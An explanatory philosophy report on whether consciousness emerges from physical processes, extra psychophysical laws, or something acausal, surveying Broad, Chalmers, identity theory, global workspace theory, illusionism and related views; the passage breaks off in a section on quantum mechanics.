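# Is Emergent Consciousness Explained by Laws or by Something Acausal?

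## What emergence, law and "acausal" mean in this debate

Emergent consciousness is the idea that felt experience arises from the organised activity of a brain, although no single nerve cell feels anything. Many philosophers and scientists accept some form of this idea but disagree about what "arises" means. On the process account, an experience is a physical process in the brain and needs no laws beyond those of physics. Others think that nature also has basic psychophysical laws, which link brain states to experiences. Still others think that experience belongs to a soul, an immaterial subject, and some of them hold that the brain produces the soul. Some views hold that experience has no effects, and others that it falls under no law. "Acausal" is now used for both, which makes the choice between laws and something acausal look simpler than it is.

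A pinprick illustrates what the dispute is about. When someone pricks a finger on a pin, receptors in the skin fire, a signal runs to the spinal cord and on to the brain, the hand jerks back, and the person says "ouch". A physiologist could in principle record every stage of this. The prick also hurts, and philosophers call this felt side of the experience phenomenal consciousness. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) counts a system as conscious if being that system feels some way from its own point of view.

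### Weak and strong emergence

In its loosest sense, "emergent" means only that a whole has a property its parts lack. The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergence by this novelty. For example, a piece of gold is shiny and a single gold atom is not. But almost everything is emergent in this sense, including, as Chalmers points out, filing cabinets and decks of cards. A more useful question is whether someone who knew everything about the parts and the laws they obey could work out the property of the whole.

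If the answer is yes but the property is still surprising, the emergence is weak. The usual example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs in steps on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. These are the only rules, and neither involves movement.

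The glider is a pattern of five live cells. Three form a row, the fourth is directly above the row's right-hand end, and the fifth is one row higher, above the middle. In the first step, the left-hand cell of the row and the topmost cell die because each has only one live neighbour. The dead cells above the left-hand end and below the middle of the row come alive because each has exactly three. After three more steps the original shape is back, one cell further along the diagonal, and it will keep crossing an empty grid for ever. The glider looks like a moving object, although no cell moves, and anyone with a pencil can work out every later step from the rule and the starting position.

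The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) gives a stricter definition. A state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means running the steps one by one. The glider is almost too easy to predict to count, since it repeats itself after four steps. Bedau's better example is the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, which after 100 steps has become five square blocks, a blinking figure, a glider and some unstable debris. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to let it run. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps, only faster. So a weakly emergent state can be very hard to predict, but it adds nothing to the basic laws.

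A feature of a system is strongly emergent when it depends on the system's parts but nobody could deduce it from them, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. On his view, someone who knew every physical fact and every fact about consciousness could deduce everything else, including the surprising phenomena of chemistry, biology and economics. If consciousness can't be deduced from physical facts, we need basic laws beyond those that physics supplies.

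*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) observes that scientists who use the word "emergence" mostly mean weak emergence. It argues that strong emergence of consciousness falls outside scientific method because it introduces new causal principles with no basis in the underlying material. Bedau similarly called strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic", but he was criticising a definition on which an emergent property directly influences the behaviour of the parts. Not every kind of strong emergence includes this influence, known as downward causation. Someone could believe that pain can't be deduced from the brain, for example, but not that pain affects neurons. Bedau's objection therefore applies much more strongly to kinds of strong emergence that include downward causation.

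Some of the confusion comes from different uses of "strong" and "weak." In *Emergence* (2013), an entry in the Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind, the philosopher David Yates reserves "strong" for emergent properties that add new causal powers, and calls a property "weak" if it is something over and above the physical but adds no such powers. Both kinds would count as strong emergence on Chalmers's definition, because neither can be deduced, even in principle, from the physical facts. This report uses Chalmers's definition.

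### Two strengths of dependence

Experience supervenes on the physical if there can be no difference in experience without a physical difference. Suppose two people are physical duplicates down to the last particle, and each pricks the same finger on the same pin. If supervenience holds, one cannot feel a sharp pain while the other feels a dull one or nothing at all. Most defenders of emergence, weak or strong, accept supervenience, but they disagree about how strong this impossibility is.

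Once the live and dead cells are in place from step to step, the glider is there too, and no possible world has the same cells without it. Philosophers call this absolute or metaphysical necessity. Two masses, by contrast, attract each other everywhere in our world with a force that weakens as the square of the distance between them, but one can describe without contradiction a world in which the force weakens faster. Physicalism, the view that everything is physical or wholly fixed by the physical, implies that pain depends on the brain as the glider depends on the cells. Chalmers holds that pain depends on the brain only by a law of nature, as the attraction depends on the masses. On his view, a physical copy of a person in pain might feel nothing in a world with other laws.

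Yates illustrates the difference by supposing that God has created all the basic physical things and made the laws of physics true. If physicalism is correct, God has nothing more to do, and pain will occur wherever there are suitable brains. If pain depends on brains only by a law of nature, God must also make true the laws that connect brains to pain.

The test is good but imperfect. It assumes that whatever the physical facts fix with absolute necessity must itself be physical, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, some philosophers reject this assumption. G. E. Moore, for example, thought that moral facts follow from natural facts with absolute necessity but are not natural facts. Someone could similarly hold that pain follows from physical facts with absolute necessity but is not physical.

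Causal closure is the claim that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Physicalists accept it, and people who believe in downward causation by something non-physical usually reject it.

### Broad's three theories

The three main views of experience follow a pattern that the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad developed for a different problem. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, Broad (1925) asked why living bodies behave so differently from lifeless ones. This is a case of the more general question of why a whole of one kind behaves differently from wholes of other kinds. One could accept the difference as an ultimate fact, but there are three types of theory that try to explain it by what the whole contains or how its contents are arranged.

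The mechanistic theory relies on deducing the behaviour of a whole from its parts, and this works for a clock. Someone who had never seen a clock could predict exactly how one would behave from its construction and the general rules about springs and rigid bodies. The prediction requires knowing how the parts behave on their own and how their separate behaviours combine. Broad insisted that the second never follows from the first. If each of two taps, running alone, puts a known amount of water into a tank every minute, those rates don't establish that the two together will deliver the sum. They will probably deliver less if the same pipe feeds both. People can predict a clock's behaviour without examining one because they have already tested the rule of combination on many other things.

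Broad illustrated irreducible laws with silver chloride. Its properties appear whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right proportions and arrangement, and only then, so the elements and their arrangement completely determine what the compound is like. But as far as Broad knew, no general rule led from elements to compounds. Studying silver, chlorine, or other compounds of either was not enough. One had to examine samples of silver chloride, and the law learned that way applied only to silver chloride. Broad called such a law "unique and ultimate", and he called the view that some wholes obey such laws the theory of emergence. Physics has since explained the chemistry, so silver chloride is no longer an example, but this doesn't undermine the idea of such a law.

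The theory of a special component supposes that the whole contains an ingredient that other wholes lack. This is an ordinary form of explanation in chemistry, where silver chloride differs from common salt because it contains silver instead of sodium. Vitalists such as Hans Driesch applied it to life, claiming that a living body contains an "entelechy", a factor that directs the matter the organism takes in and is missing from stones and corpses. Broad rejected entelechies, which nobody had ever isolated. He thought people accepted them because they found the clock model unsatisfactory and did not see that an irreducible law was another option.

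When applied to experience instead of life, the three theories become the process account, the psychophysical law and the soul. Broad himself extended them to the mind in the last chapter of the book, where he sorts theories of mind and matter into seventeen types. According to Reductive Materialism, having a mind is just having a body that behaves or changes internally in certain ways. According to Emergent Materialism, mental characteristics belong to material things but do not reduce to material characteristics. Broad called belief in entelechies the biological counterpart of Descartes's dualism, in which mind and body are two different substances.

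The fit is not exact at either of the first two points. The process account is broader than the clock model, because many physicalists hold that pain is a physical process while admitting that nobody can deduce it from a description of a brain. They blame the peculiar concepts people use to think about their own experiences. As for psychophysical laws, Broad used "trans-ordinal law" for any law that connects the properties of one level of organisation with those of the next. He called laws that connect the motions of particles with qualities such as a colour or a smell "trans-physical", and was much surer that these could not be deduced. Breathing is a movement, so someone might one day deduce it, but he thought not even a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms would predict a smell.

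### Three senses of "acausal"

None of these theories makes experience acausal by its structure alone. That conclusion requires further claims, and "acausal" has at least three meanings.

"Acausal" can mean "without effects". Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes experience and that experience causes nothing physical. On this view, when a pin pricks your hand, nerve activity makes the hand jerk back and also produces the pain, but the pain does not move the hand or make you say "ouch". The pain still has a cause, and it may fall under a strict law.

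"Acausal" can also mean "without a determining cause or law". Pain would be acausal in this sense if a person's brain went through exactly the same states on two occasions, but a pinprick hurt only the first time and nothing determined the difference. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing determines when a radioactive atom decays, but a statistical law gives the odds. A pain that followed fixed odds would likewise lack a determining cause but still be subject to law. It would be lawless only if there were no odds either. Even a lawless pain could have effects, such as making the hand jerk.

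The remaining sense of "acausal" is "matched to physical events with no causal link". Spinoza's parallelism is the standard example. On the usual reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, mental events cause other mental events and physical events cause other physical events, but nothing in either series causes anything in the other. The pin would then act on the nerves and the nerves on the hand, while the pain would have mental causes and still match the physical events. Broad remarked that if causation is only regular sequence and accompaniment, parallelism and interaction are the same thing. To keep them distinct, the parallelist needs a richer idea of causation, on which one event produces another.

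### Laws and bearers

Belief in a soul concerns what has the experience (its bearer), while the claim that experience is lawless concerns whether any law of nature covers it. The two views are independent, so a person can accept both, neither, or only one of them.

| | The brain or organism has the experience | An immaterial subject has the experience |
|---|---|---|
| **A law covers it** | The process account, by the laws of physics; the view that there are psychophysical laws | A soul that brains of a certain kind produce by law |
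| **No law covers it** | A living body whose pains follow no law, not even a statistical one; Davidson's anomalous monism comes near | A soul whose arrival or choices follow no law |

Some people believe in both laws and a soul. Emergent dualism, due mainly to the philosopher William Hasker, is the view that a brain produces an immaterial subject, and the brain could do so with complete regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for such a subject that starts from laws. The boundary of a living body is vague at the scale of particles, since there is no exact answer as to which particles belong to it, but basic laws presumably do not refer to vague things. So if a basic law assigns experience to anything, it must assign it to something with no vague edges, and an immaterial mind would fit. The premise is open to doubt, since basic laws may tolerate some vagueness,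 but anyone who accepts the argument believes in a soul because of a claim about laws. Broad's entelechies were not especially lawless either. He drew a faint comparison between their influence on matter and the rules in organic chemistry about where new groups will attach to a benzene ring.

The best-known model of a mind that escapes law without having a soul is Donald Davidson's anomalous monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, Davidson held that thoughts and actions are physical events, but that psychology cannot yield exceptionless laws to predict or explain them. On his view there is no separate mental substance and mental events have real causal powers, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, no appeal to fundamental laws can explain their causal relations with physical things. The model is an imperfect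 example because Davidson's subject was thought and action more than felt experience, and because each mental event still falls under strict laws when described in physical terms. A purer case is the person with the two pinpricks, if that person is a living body and nothing more. I know of no contradiction in that description, though it is hard to see what evidence could support it.

 The report's own verdict aside, that description is at least consistent.

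Davidson sorted theories with a similar grid and placed Descartes among those who believe in separate substances that no laws connect. Most people who contrast "soul" with "law" probably have this kind of soul in mind.

Whether experience has effects is a separate question from the two in the table. A psychophysical law might produce experience that has no effects, or experience that acts back on the neurons. Chalmers leaves both possibilities open, and thinks that if there is any downward causation, quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find it. A soul could also have no effects, though few people who believe in souls would welcome that view.

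## The view that experience is a physical process

Defenders of the process account often compare pain with the temperature of a gas. No single molecule is hot or cold, and people used thermometers for two centuries before anyone knew what temperature was. Once physicists understood how molecules move, they could explain temperature without adding a law of nature linking that motion to temperature. If pain is like temperature, brain science may one day explain it without psychophysical laws or a soul. Whether the comparison holds depends on how the explanation of temperature works.

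### Functional reduction

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim described explanations of this kind in three steps. *Functional Reduction with a Third Step* (Endicott, 2023) quotes his example of the gene. A biologist first defines a gene by its causal role, which is to encode and transmit genetic information. She then finds what fills this role, which on Earth is DNA. Finally, she uses molecular biology to explain how DNA does it.

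The same steps work for the temperature of a gas. Temperature is, by definition, whatever evens out when two gases are in contact, makes a gas in a sealed container press harder on the walls as it rises, and drives the liquid up a thermometer. This definition does not mention molecules. Experiment and theory then show that in a gas the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, their average energy of motion, plays this role. As Block reports in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, the philosopher Frank Jackson argued from these two steps that temperature in gases is mean molecular kinetic energy.

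A short calculation shows how moving molecules can play the role of pressure. Suppose a box of length L holds N molecules, each of mass m. A molecule that hits the end wall at speed u and bounces straight back gives the wall momentum 2mu. It returns after a time 2L/u, so its average force on the wall is mu²/L. Molecules move equally in all directions, so the average of u² is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average of v², where v is a molecule's full speed. Adding up the forces from all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure P, so PV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3, where V is the volume of the box.

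Chemists had already found by experiment that PV = NT, with the temperature T measured in units of energy. The two equations agree if T = m⟨v²⟩/3, which is two-thirds of the mean kinetic energy. Treating temperature as molecular motion also explains why a gas warms when compressed. As McKenzie notes, pushing a piston slowly into a gas raises the average kinetic energy of the molecules, because they rebound from the advancing wall faster than they arrived. It also explains why temperature is precise only for large numbers of molecules. According to *What is emergence, after all?*, the temperature of N molecules is uncertain by a fraction of about 1/√N, which is ten per cent for a hundred molecules but one part in a hundred billion for 10²².

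In *The Material Mind*, Kistler traces a logical puzzle about how such a deduction is possible to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who pointed out that the word "temperature" does not occur in the laws of mechanics. A valid deduction can't have a term in its conclusion that is missing from its premises, so the reduction needs a statement that links the two vocabularies. If that statement were a basic law, temperature would be as irreducible as pain is on Chalmers's view. Functional reduction gets the link from the definition of temperature instead. *Is Functional Reduction Logical Reduction?* objects that people still have to discover by experiment what fills the role, and that this discovery amounts to a local linking law. But someone who knew all the facts about the molecules could calculate that their kinetic energy fills the role, as the box shows. This is why Endicott thinks the third step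 is essential. Without that step, DNA's transmission of genetic information might be a brute fact, and a physicalist cannot accept brute facts of that kind.

This conclusion applies only to temperature in gases. Te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz (2022) consider it a serious problem for reducing thermodynamics that different physical systems can realise the same large-scale property. For example, the light inside a hot, airless oven has a temperature but contains no molecules.

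Kim gives a simple example of the same method applied to experience, with the physiology only as a placeholder. To be in pain is to be in a state that is caused by tissue damage and causes winces and groans. In humans, stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, has those causes and effects. Jones's C-fibres are being stimulated, so Jones is in pain. Physiologists can then explain how nerve cells pass on the signal by opening channels that let charged atoms into the cell.

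David Lewis defined each experience by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. He argued that physical states fill these roles, so experiences are physical states. The argument is valid, and most brain scientists would accept that physical states fill the roles, so the dispute is over the definition. If pain is whatever fills the pain role, nothing is left to explain once we know how nerve cells fill it. But many people think that "it hurts" means more than "I am in a state that makes me wince", and the knowledge and zombie arguments build on that thought. Kim doubted that felt qualities have functional definitions, so his reduction of the mind was only partial.

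### Experience as a brain process

Identity theorists don't need the definition. They hold that an experience is a brain process in the way that water is H₂O, which nobody learned by thinking about the word "water". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, the modern theory began with U. T. Place and Herbert Feigl in the 1950s, and J. J. C. Smart soon joined them. They argued that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to one thing, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. If identity theorists are right, Aristotle's headaches were brain processes even though he thought that the brain cooled the blood.

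Smart meant that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes, not merely that they accompany them or happen in the same place. In a passage that the MIT Open Learning Library reproduces, he compares this to the identity of 7 with the smallest prime number greater than 5. So if the brain process is between your ears, the sensation is too, although it doesn't feel that way. In the same way, a visitor to a medical school may know that the professor of anatomy hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does, even if they are the same person.

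Suppose scientists found that people feel pain exactly when a certain brain process occurs. Someone could say that pain is the process, or that a law of nature links the two, and no brain scan could show which is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, Place preferred identity because it could explain more than a mere correlation could. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin have developed this argument, and Endicott finds it plausible. If Clark Kent and Superman were two people, we would need to explain why they are always in the same place, but if they are one person, there is nothing to explain. Feigl called the extra laws that dualists need "nomological danglers", because they would be unconnected to the rest of science. Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, argues that present-day identity theorists should accept more or less the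 claims that Smart defended in 1959.

The identity theory's simplicity is an advantage, but the comparison with water is not perfect. Chemists can explain why water expands when it freezes. Its H₂O molecules settle into an open structure that takes up more room. Nobody can yet explain in this way why a particular brain process hurts.

Saul Kripke turned this difference into an objection. It seems possible for molecules to move without any heat, but Kripke argued that we are really imagining molecular motion that nobody feels as heat. It also seems possible for the brain process to occur without pain, but here the same explanation fails, since a pain that doesn't feel like pain isn't pain. One reply, in the encyclopedia entry, is that if being conscious of a pain is the brain perceiving one of its own states, that state could exist unperceived, like a damaged tooth that a person has not noticed.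 This is coherent, but most people use "pain" to mean the feeling, so Kripke's question now applies to the brain's perception of the state instead of the state itself.

Another objection is that an octopus might be in pain although its brain is very unlike ours. Lewis allowed that "pain" might pick out one physical property in people and another in octopuses. Block argues that if the two pains feel alike, a physicalist has to say which physical similarity makes them alike, and identifying the property that plays the role of pain in each animal does not do that. An identity theorist can answer that the brain processes are similar too, and would then expect one person's toothache to be very like another's and somewhat like a cat's. If the processes turned out to have nothing relevant in common, the identity theorist would have to give up either the identity or the claim that the pains feel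 alike.

### When a higher level has its own laws

*What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (Carroll and Parola, 2024) gives a precise condition that explains how there can be laws of psychology if physics governs every particle. The condition involves a detailed "micro" description of a system, a simpler "macro" description, and a map that takes each micro state to a macro state. The macro theory emerges from the micro theory if mapping the present micro state and then applying the macro law gives the same result as applying the micro law and then mapping. In symbols, if Φ is the map and E gives the state one step later, then Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a)) for every micro state a in the range where the theory applies.

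The condition is easy to check in a ring of four cells. Each cell is on (1) or off (0), and at every step it copies its left neighbour, with the first cell copying the last. We can compare two macro descriptions: the number of cells that are on in the whole ring, and the number that are on among the first two.

| Start | After one step | On in the whole ring | On among the first two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
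| 1100 | 0110 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 1 |
| 1101 | 1110 | 3, then 3 | 2, then 2 |

The number of cells that are on in the whole ring obeys a law of its own, which is that it never changes. Someone who knew only that two cells were on could predict that two would be on at the next step, without knowing which of the six arrangements the ring was in. The number among the first two cells obeys no such law. It starts at 2 in both rows, then becomes 1 in one row and stays 2 in the other, so its current value does not determine its next one. Both numbers are equally physical, and each follows from the state of the cells at any moment, but only the number in the whole ring gives a theory.

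A macro law can also describe change. If the cells are numbered 1 to 4, each step swaps the number of odd-numbered cells that are on with the number of even-numbered cells that are on. This law follows from the copying rule, so it doesn't have to be added separately.

Carroll and Parola sort such cases by how the map works. In type 0 the micro description has no separate parts. In quantum mechanics, for example, a single state generally describes all the particles together, because particles can be entangled and so lack complete states of their own. Ordinary classical motion emerges only in special conditions, where entanglement plays no important role. In type 1 each part of the macro system consists of a local group of micro parts. The map may be a simple formula, as for temperature, or may have to list the right arrangements one by one, as for the glider in the Game of Life. In type 2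 the macro description ignores which micro parts are near each other. They think mental states may be like this, since a mental state can depend on the state of all the neurons without belonging to any local group. In all three types the micro level completely determines the macro level, so they are forms of weak emergence. A further type, closer to strong emergence, adds variables that the micro state does not determine.

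This shows how psychology can have its own laws in a purely physical world. It does not show that felt experience is physical, because the condition takes the map as given. A defender of psychophysical laws could draw the same diagram, with brain states below and experiences above, and say that the map is a basic law. We know that the map for temperature is not a basic law, because it follows from the definition of temperature and the mechanics. Carroll and Parola's condition therefore supports the process account only when combined with functional reduction or an identity claim.

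### What a workspace explains

Global workspace theory is among the best-developed process accounts. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed it into a theory of brain networks. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the theory, specialised systems in the brain process sights, sounds, touch and so on at the same time, without consciousness. Their results compete for a place in a central workspace, which broadcasts the winning result to systems all over the brain. On this theory, a person is conscious of whatever the workspace is broadcasting.

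In the pinprick example, the hand can jerk back by reflex before any broadcast. When the signal from the finger reaches the workspace, it becomes available to the systems for speech, memory and planning, so the person can say "ouch", remember the pin and look for a plaster. Attention helps determine which signals reach the workspace. The theory can also make sense of an example in the encyclopedia entry on identity theory, in which a cyclist realises that he has crossed a bridge and avoided the traffic but remembers none of it. Information about the road guided his steering without being broadcast widely enough for him to report it.

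The philosopher Ned Block calls this kind of availability access consciousness, which *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) describes as availability "for reasoning and the rational guidance of speech and action". Access has a causal role, so functional reduction suits it well. A researcher can define access by what it lets people do, find the network that makes this possible, and explain how the network spreads a signal.

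Block and others doubt that access is all there is to experience. Some of their evidence comes from partial-report experiments, in which people who glimpse a grid of twelve letters can usually name only about four. But if a tone played just after the grid vanishes tells them which row to report, they can name most of that row, whichever it is. Block's side concludes that people saw more than they could report. Their opponents can reply that the brain stored the letters unconsciously until the tone selected some of them. The results alone don't settle this, because the dispute is partly over what would count as an unreported experience.

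Defenders of global workspace theory differ over how much it claims. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) distinguishes a cautious reading, that a workspace is enough for consciousness in healthy adult humans, from an ambitious one, that a workspace in any system is evidence of consciousness. The ambitious reading has the awkward consequence that even a network of two outer neurons connected to a tiny workspace would show evidence of consciousness, because it meets the theory's functional criteria. In 2017, Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider proposed a functional definition of consciousness that could in principle apply to machines, but they left open the question of phenomenal consciousness.

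Critics say that the theory therefore explains what consciousness does but not why it feels like anything. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025), for example, treats broadcasting as an effect of consciousness and looks elsewhere for what generates consciousness. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, proponents answer that global availability is central to what people mean in practice by conscious experience. This is Lewis's premise again, and anyone who rejected it for pain will reject it here. A proponent could instead claim that experience is identical to broadcasting and that this identity is an empirical discovery. Asking why broadcasting feels like something would then be as misplaced as asking why H₂O is accompanied by water, but the proponent would need evidence that favours identity over a law linking the two.

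In *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*, Baetu (2023) rejects the assumption behind the criticism, that having a functional definition is what separates the easy problems of the life sciences from a uniquely hard one. If he is right, the lack of an agreed definition of pain is not by itself a reason to expect that no mechanism could explain it.

### Illusionism

Illusionism explains why a complete account of the brain would still seem to leave something out. Its best-known defenders, Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, agree that pinpricks hurt in the everyday sense, since people dislike them, complain about them and try to avoid them. But they deny that the hurt has a further private quality that no physical description could capture. On their view, the brain represents its own states in a way that makes such a quality seem to be there.

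Place had already made a more limited argument of this kind. If you stare at a bright lamp and then look at a white wall, you may see a green patch, although nothing on the wall is green and nothing in your brain need be. Place called it the phenomenological fallacy to conclude that there is a green thing in your mind. He thought that a person who reports a green after-image is saying that the experience is like the one people have when they look at a green patch of light, not describing something on an inner screen. Smart compared mental images to the average plumber, whom we can talk about although there is no such person. Place and Smart denied only the inner object, and illusionists extend the argument to the inner quality.

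An illusionist must explain how the illusion arises. One possible explanation draws on David Armstrong's suggestion that consciousness is the brain's perception of itself. With your eyes shut, you can tell how far your elbow is bent without learning anything about the nerves involved. Similarly, by perceiving a brain process, we might learn that something is going on and how it resembles other experiences, but nothing about neurons. A complicated process would then seem simple and impossible to describe. Smart added that the brain may perceive its own perceptions, but that the last perception in the series always goes unperceived, which may help explain the feeling that something escapes us.

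The main argument for illusionism concerns why people believe that experience is more than a brain process. When people say that it is, their lips and tongues move, and these movements are physical events. If causal closure is true, any physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. A complete brain science could then explain why people hold this belief without mentioning anything beyond brain processes. People would hold the belief whether or not it was true, so their conviction would be weak evidence for it.

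The usual objection to illusionism is that illusions of pain are impossible. A straight stick can look bent in water, but if you seem to be in agony, you are in agony. Illusionists reply that "seeming" here means that the brain represents itself as being in a certain kind of state, which a physical system can do. Critics think this reply leaves out how pain feels, which is what they were asking about. The argument from belief doesn't depend on who is right about this, but it does depend on causal closure and on an actual explanation of the conviction, which so far exists only in sketches. It is also an argument only against an extra ingredient beyond the physical process. If pain is a brain process, as identity theorists think, it can be among the causes of what people say about it.

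### Non-reductive physicalism

Many physicalists think that pain depends entirely on physical processes but is not identical to any kind of physical process. Crane (2001), in *The significance of emergence*, defines non-reductive physicalism as the view that mental properties are distinct from physical properties and are properties of physical objects. The ring of cells shows how both can be true. Having two cells on is a different property from having the arrangement 1100, because five other arrangements also have two cells on. But it is still a property of the ring and needs no law beyond the copying rule.

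The philosopher Jessica Wilson uses causal powers to make this idea more precise. On her account, a weakly emergent property has some, but not all, of the powers of the physical state that realises it. Ann's brain state might have the power to make her say "ouch" and to produce a certain pattern on a scanner. Her pain has only the first power, and Ben's pain could make him say "ouch" too, even if his scan looked different. Pain is then real and distinct from the brain state, but it adds no new powers or laws.

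Crane doubts that non-reductive physicalism is stable. Terence Horgan requires a materialist to allow no unexplained basic laws outside physics. He uses this requirement to separate non-reductive physicalists, who accept it, from emergentists, who believe in basic laws of higher levels. Crane replies that both groups take mental properties to be distinct from physical ones and dependent on them, and that they differ only over whether the dependence must have an explanation. This seems right about any non-reductive physicalist who says that nobody could explain, even in principle, why a certain brain state is painful. Such a person accepts a link that nothing in physics explains, even if they call it physical. Crane's reply is less convincing against Wilson, because she says what the dependence consists in. But her account fits experience only if a pain is nothing more than its powers, so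 she faces the same question as Lewis about what it is to hurt.

Kistler's position lies between the two. He calls mental properties emergent but thinks they are reducible in principle, if someone can find the law of composition responsible for them. In *The Causal Efficacy of High-Level Properties*, a later chapter of his book, he argues that reducing a property does not mean identifying it with its base, and that the property can have effects of its own whether or not anyone reduces it. His answer on laws depends on the kind of composition law involved. A general rule for combining parts, like the one that lets people predict clocks, adds nothing special to nature, but a law that holds only for brains is the "unique and ultimate" kind that Broad had in mind.

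### Process metaphysics

Process metaphysics is a more general doctrine than the process account, despite the similar names. Its defenders think that the world fundamentally consists of organised processes, and that things such as particles are secondary. A candle flame, for example, is a process whose molecules change from moment to moment, and it lasts only while wax keeps melting, rising and burning in the same pattern.

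Mark Bickhard uses this idea against Kim's argument that wholes can have no causal powers beyond those of their parts. Kim seems to assume that basic particles have all the causal power and that arranging them adds none. Bickhard replies that modern physics describes fields, not little solid bodies, and that fields are processes that always have some organisation. He argues that if organisation could not have causal power, nothing would have any.

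Evan Thompson describes nature as a web of processes with no basic particulars underneath, according to Fournier (2013) in *The Conceptual Span and Plausibility of Emergence*. Thompson thinks that organisation gives a living system new causal powers, and that the beginnings of cognition are already present in a single cell. Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, similarly starts from a protocell that keeps itself alive through its exchanges with its surroundings. He uses it to show how goals and actions can arise without a separate substance, although nobody could derive all of an agent's properties from lower levels.

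Taking organisation as basic does not in itself add any laws. Physics already takes account of how things are arranged. The copying rule for the ring of cells, for example, can't be applied without knowing their order. Bickhard's reply to Kim therefore allows wholes to have causal powers without settling whether those powers go beyond known physics. Thompson's new causal powers are weakly emergent if every molecule in a cell moves as the laws for molecules and their surroundings imply. If some molecules move differently because they are in a living cell, nature has an extra law that depends on organisation. Carroll and Parola describe such a law, with a term that is zero in ordinary experiments and nonzero only when atoms are arranged as they are in a brain. They add that everything we know about quantum fields counts against it.

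Fournier accepts Thompson's claim about cells but rejects his holism and his view that physics has no basic level. One of Thompson's examples is a thin layer of fluid heated from below, which organises itself into regular rolling currents. The rolls constrain where each molecule goes, but the ordinary equations for fluids, together with the heat and the shape of the container, already yield the rolls, so the example doesn't require a new law. Rolling fluids and candle flames are organised processes, and presumably neither feels anything, so a defender of a process account of experience must still say which kind of organisation is an experience and why.

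## The view that experience follows from extra laws of nature

Someone who thinks that physics cannot explain why some brain activity hurts can suppose that nature might have a few basic laws beyond those already in physics, including psychophysical laws. This does not require believing in souls. The idea comes from older theories about chemistry and life, and experience became its main example only after scientists had explained most of the chemical and biological ones.

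### From Mill to Broad

John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways that causes combine in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). In some cases, each cause contributes exactly what it would have contributed alone. If a current would carry a boat three metres north in a second and the wind would push it four metres east, together they move it five metres along the diagonal. Mill called the laws in such cases homopathic. In other cases, the joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects, and a "heteropathic" law is needed to describe it. Water, for example, behaves nothing like hydrogen or oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill thought that heteropathic laws govern living things and add to the basic laws of physics without replacing them. In 1875, George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" for the effects that heteropathic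 laws describe.

The combined effect of several causes can differ from the sum of their separate effects without requiring a new basic law. Hilbert and Sartenaer's *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* mentions Alexander Bain's example that tripling a dose of medicine does not make a patient recover three times as fast. Ordinary chemistry may explain this, since a single dose may already occupy most of the molecules that the drug acts on. The emergentists therefore needed a stricter test than Mill's.

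Samuel Alexander and the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan made emergence popular in the early 1920s. Alexander held that life is a new quality with special laws of behaviour, and that investigators must accept it with "natural piety" because it has no explanation. Lloyd Morgan also recommended a kind of reverence. However, Alexander may not have believed in extra basic laws, since he also described his view as a form of identity theory. Whether a law of nature may go unexplained is a separate dispute.

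Broad supplied the stricter test of deducibility. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of his 1925 book, he arranged things in orders, with living bodies made of chemical compounds and compounds made of elements. Trans-ordinal laws link one order to the next, while intra-ordinal laws connect properties within a single order. A living body has weight, as a stone does. Much about its heartbeat might follow from the chemistry and structure of the heart. But its power to reproduce might be an "ultimate characteristic", which does not follow from anything at a lower level and needs a trans-ordinal law.

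Broad saw nothing unscientific in such a law. Once scientists have found one, they can use it to make predictions and plan experiments. The laws can also form patterns. For example, chemists learned by examining compounds that those containing a carboxyl group (COOH) are acids. Such patterns matter for experience because without them there would have to be an endless list of laws, one for every possible brain state.

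### What quantum mechanics took away

Broad imagined an archangel who can see atoms but cannot predict a smell. If chemistry is mechanistic after all, as later science suggests, the archangel could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, with three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that ammonia is a gas that dissolves easily in water. He could also predict what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. The emergentists would be left with only the smell itself as something he could not predict.

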